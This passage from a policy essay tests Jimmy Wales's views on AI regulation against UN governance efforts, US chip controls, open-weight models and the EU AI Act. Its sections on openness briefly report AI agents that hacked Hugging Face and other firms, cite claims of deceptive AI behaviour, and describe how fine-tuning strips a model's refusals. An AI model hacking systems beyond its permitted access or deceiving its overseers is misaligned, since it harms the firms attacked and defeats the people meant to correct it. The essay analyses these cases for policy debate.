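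The evidence on attacks supports Wales's view of what happens after publication. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were combining software designed to test an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers.

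The agency did not separate the attacks by type of model, which matters because a company can cut off a reseller it detects but not a downloaded copy. The agency also said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. For now, organisations can do a good deal to protect themselves with ordinary security work, whoever controls the models.

Chip controls are the best evidence against Wales's view. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to access chips they couldn't import. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026),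 Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

If that estimate is right, one government could seriously slow a leading supplier of open models without contacting any individual developer. But the rule is only weeks old, and it can't recall copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The earlier use of foreign data centres also shows how a company can get round a chip control until the government closes the loophole.

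This form of control also weakens with time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. According to Wales in November 2026, open models were only a few months behind frontier ones. If so, a rule that covers only frontier developers might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to regulate companies like Moonshot before they publish their weights. That is politically difficult, but such companies are much easier to find than tens of thousands of individuals. Wales's argument therefore works well for models already in circulation but poorly for models not yet trained.

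### What the UN did next

Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, told the BBC that he favoured a body similar to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Countries agree on standards through ICAO, then write and enforce their own rules. ICAO "is not a global regulator", according to *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, a page from the UN's regional information centre, so the BBC overstates its powers by describing it as regulating global air travel.

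A body like that would not need to police individual programmers, so Wales's objection largely doesn't apply to Opp's proposal. The proposal is weaker in another respect, because countries can enforce aviation standards by refusing to let an aircraft land, but they have no similar checkpoint for a downloaded AI model.

The advisory body that Guterres was setting up published its final report on 19 September 2024 (UN, 2024). Its members did not recommend a regulator, writing that the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far" and that member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. They came closest to Wales's view when discussing nuclear inspections, where they wrote that nuclear weapons are "expensive to build and difficult to hide" and that weaponised AI "promises to be neither".

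The members did leave room for a stronger agency later, for example if there were a prospect of uncontrollable AI systems or signs of superintelligence. They also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two of the lighter bodies that had been proposed. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither has the power to license, inspect or fine anyone. The Dialogue's list of subjects also includes the development of open AI models.

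The United States still objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN record. The American representative told the UN not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The diplomat Lauren Lovelace added, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Associated Press report *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

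Haren was right to expect trouble from states, but he named the wrong ones. Russia and China voted for the panel, and Iran's representative asked for developing countries to have a voice in it. They gave up very little by supporting it, since the panel can't make them do anything. The refusal that matters most came from the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

The panel issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He said science could not guarantee that a more capable system would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That sounds close to the advisory body's first trigger, but only member states can decide to act on it.

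Delegations from 163 countries then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They adopted no binding rules. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three international lawyers in EJIL: Talk!, compared the participants' statements and found no shared approach to human rights, or even to basic principles of governance. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The lawyers saw more hope of commitments on access to the technology.

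None of this amounts to regulation, so Wales's prediction about the UN has held so far. There is less support for his reason. The advisory body blamed an unproven case and reluctant governments, and the United States objected on grounds of sovereignty. The UN never got as far as trying to regulate individual developers.

An international agreement also doesn't have to go through the UN. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). One question in the podcast's introduction is whether chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could buy time. Such an agreement would target the chips and data centres that individual developers don't have. The two governments would still need to trust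 each other's inspections, and Wyckoff (2026) reports in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build its own institutions for AI governance.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments before a wider UN review of digital policy that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

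## Wales on European AI law and open models

In July 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Wales said he expected the law to hurt Europe. He was probably speaking at the launch of OpenUK's report on openness in AI. Speed quotes him calling the act "a classic European attempt to regulate something" that was "just going to completely leave Europe behind the US".

Wales gave no reason in that sentence, but Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, gave several at the same discussion. She called the draft very prescriptive and hard to follow, and said its exclusions for open-source software "don't go far enough". Speed describes Wales as agreeing with her but doesn't quote him on any of these points. European executives had published a similar warning two weeks earlier. Georg Ringe, co-founder of the Hamburg Network for AI & Law, told Fortune (2023) that the biggest companies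 could probably cope with the law and that start-ups would bear most of the burden.

*Can Open Source save AI?* (Collins, 2023) quotes Wales as saying at the launch, "We can't assume there are six companies we can regulate." He pointed to the millions of hobbyists already using AI image tools or writing their own software. In Collins's paraphrase, Wales said we can't blame the tools, but we can legislate against what people create with them. He used Photoshop as his example, as he did in the BBC article two months later, saying that people could always fake an image with it and that now the fakes would look more real. OpenUK's press release, *State of Open UK Phase 2 AI research* (Lwin, 2023), also quotes him asking for "collaboration between industry, government and individuals". He seems to have wanted some law, as long as it dealt with harmful uses and did not restrict the software itself.

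### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

That autumn Wales signed the joint statement that Mozilla published. He is 29th on a list that has since grown to 1,821 names. The signatories accept that criminals can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but say the same is true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They call it naive or dangerous to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against "society-scale harm". Because of the word "only", someone could agree with that sentence and still want a company to keep its most dangerous model private.

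The signatories also warn that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. They don't define the wrong kind or give an example, and they might not have agreed on one. They include academics, civil liberties campaigners, Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral releases open models, and Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister. Because the signatories said their views differed, the text is weak evidence of what Wales thinks about any single point in it.

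The document Wales signed calls for investment in helping regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems". This is the most surprising passage for him to have signed, because two months earlier he had told the BBC that regulating individual developers was never going to happen.

The two positions are compatible if the rules apply only to the few companies that train large systems. But Wales doesn't appear to have drawn that distinction, and his remark about the six companies comes closer to rejecting it. He has distinguished large firms from small ones mainly by their ability to bear the cost of regulation. ITPro's *Jimmy Wales* reports him telling a 2023 conference that giant companies would absorb the expense of Britain's Online Safety Bill while start-ups struggled. That is a reason to spare small firms, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should monitor the large ones.

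Wales has since fought a rule based on size. The bill became the Online Safety Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "Category 1" services. Writing for the Wikimedia Foundation in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026) complains that the law selects these services by number of users and by features instead of by risk. They must offer identity checks and let users filter out unverified users. In PoliticsHome's *Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales Warns Of "Political Showdown" With UK Government*, an interview from about autumn 2025, Wales objects that an editor could win a dispute over an article by blocking the other editor. He adds that volunteers in Iran and Russia depend on privacy for their safety, and that Wikipedia would refuse to identify its users. According to JURIST's *UK court dismisses challenge to anticipated government categorization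 of Wikipedia* (2025), the Foundation supports the Act apart from Category 1 status for Wikipedia. It lost its High Court challenge over the expected categorization in August 2025, but in July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, left Wikipedia out of Category 1 and put it on a watch list. Wales goes further and calls the whole Act "very poorly thought-out", but his detailed objections are to particular rules and their effects on volunteers, and he accepts legal limits on threats and revenge porn.

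### Whether openness makes AI safer

The claim that public scrutiny makes technology safer has held up well in software. Many people can read open code and find flaws, the maintainers publish fixes, and users install them because the flaws put them at risk. This works less well for AI models. Researchers who have the weights can test a model much more thoroughly than customers of a closed service can. But if they find that it gives useful help with a biological weapon, someone who wants the weapon will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a corrected one. Wikipedia avoids this problem because everyone reads the same live copy, so an editor can undo damage for all readers at once.

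People can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has already learned the dangerous material, and a fairly small amount of further training can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing the material beforehand. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models that material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering protects less against people who can find that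 information elsewhere.

Defenders of openness reply that closed systems fail too, and a recent case supports them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face, a major host of open models, and three other firms. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private, but this did not protect the victims. It did allow the companies to switch the agents off and correct the models, and the Commission knows whom to question. Neither would be true of a copy of an open model that a stranger had modified at home.

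The other half of the reply is that if only a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide who may use them and on what terms, and outsiders have to take much of what they say about safety on trust. This seems right, but open release doesn't remove the problem, because a company that can afford to train the next model keeps a large advantage. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, signed the statement alongside Wales. A year later, the institute's *The Openness Imperative* (2024) warned that openness could become a "fake veneer" over further consolidation by large technology companies.

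The strength of the case for openness depends on the worst thing a stranger could do with a copy of the model. Society can recover from spam and most fraud, so the benefits of access may well outweigh them. Those benefits are much less likely to outweigh a pandemic that a model helped an amateur to start. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes tiered release, in which developers must demonstrate more before releasing a model more openly. The paper supports European open-weight developers and warns of "a single misuse incident discrediting openness altogether". Tiered release is compatible with the joint statement, though some of the signatories would surely object.

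### What the EU AI Act does to developers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Next Web reports that the rules cover anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever they are based. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

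Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore face a fine of up to 30% of a year's revenue, while the maximum for a company with a turnover of €500 million or more is 3%. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so a start-up may never face a fine that large, but the rule gives some support to the worry about small companies.

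Under the Act, a provider that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights public, is exempt from preparing the technical documentation that other providers must provide to regulators and to businesses building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Meta's Llama licences probably don't qualify as free, because they restrict use by very large companies. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) describes the definition of open-source AI as unsettled, so there will be disputes about who gets the exemption.

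The exemption from documentation ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters times the training tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

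which is just under the line. Doubling the training data would put it over. Its developer would then have to test the model, reduce the systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights were public.

Wales's hobbyists are mostly exempt from the duties of a model provider. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For the model above, that is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second about 950 years. European law therefore distinguishes between large and small developers, which Wales did not do.

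It is much less clear that the law can control the large ones. A recall order can stop a company from distributing an open model, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The hacking incidents are the first big test. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, with some arguing that its research exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can evidently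 do damage before its developer puts it on the market.

Lawmakers have also softened the Act's rules on uses of AI. An amending package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the same package bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Wales would presumably agree that such images are harmful, since he calls revenge porn abuse, but the ban applies to the tool as well as to the person who uses it.

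### Whether the law has held Europe back

Europe was already behind the United States in AI when Wales predicted that it would be, and it still is. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were on the market by then, while the AI Act was still a draft, and its first version, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Duties on those models began only in August 2025. Investors may have stayed away in anticipation of the Act, but it can't have caused the lead that American companies built up before it took shape.

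Figures in Speed's article suggest that money mattered more. In 2022, EU countries and the United States each accounted for 14% of contributions to public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so Europe was not short of people writing AI software. Speed puts venture capital investment in 2023 so far at $461.4 billion in the United States and $29.2 billion in Britain. Those figures are too large to be right for that period, and may be running totals. If the ratio is roughly correct, American companies received about 16 times as much as British ones, or three times as much per head of population. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act can't be the direct cause of that gap.

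The evidence that European law delays products is stronger. Fortune (2025) lists AI products that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple launched late in Europe, and attributes the delays to regulation. OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain in January 2025. None of the AI Act's duties applied yet, and they would not cover Britain anyway, so older rules on data and competition are the more likely obstacle. This evidence supports Wales's general complaint about European regulation better than his complaint about the Act. It also concerns access to American products, which is a different problem from Europeans failing to build their own.

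According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, OpenAI's advice to Europe includes simplifying its rules and at least quadrupling its computing capacity by 2030. OpenAI would profit from both. Even so, it evidently doesn't think simpler rules would be enough, although it has good reason to blame regulation.

Others deny that regulation and innovation conflict. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) defends the AI Act by analogy with aviation and medicines, where rules helped to make new products trustworthy. Those industries show that innovation can survive strict regulation. But the United States also regulates aircraft and medicines strictly, so they don't show what happens when one region is much stricter than its main competitor. Britain is a better comparison because it has similar shortages of capital but is outside the Act. If the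 Act is what holds Europe back, British AI companies should start to outperform their EU rivals now that the Commission can enforce it.
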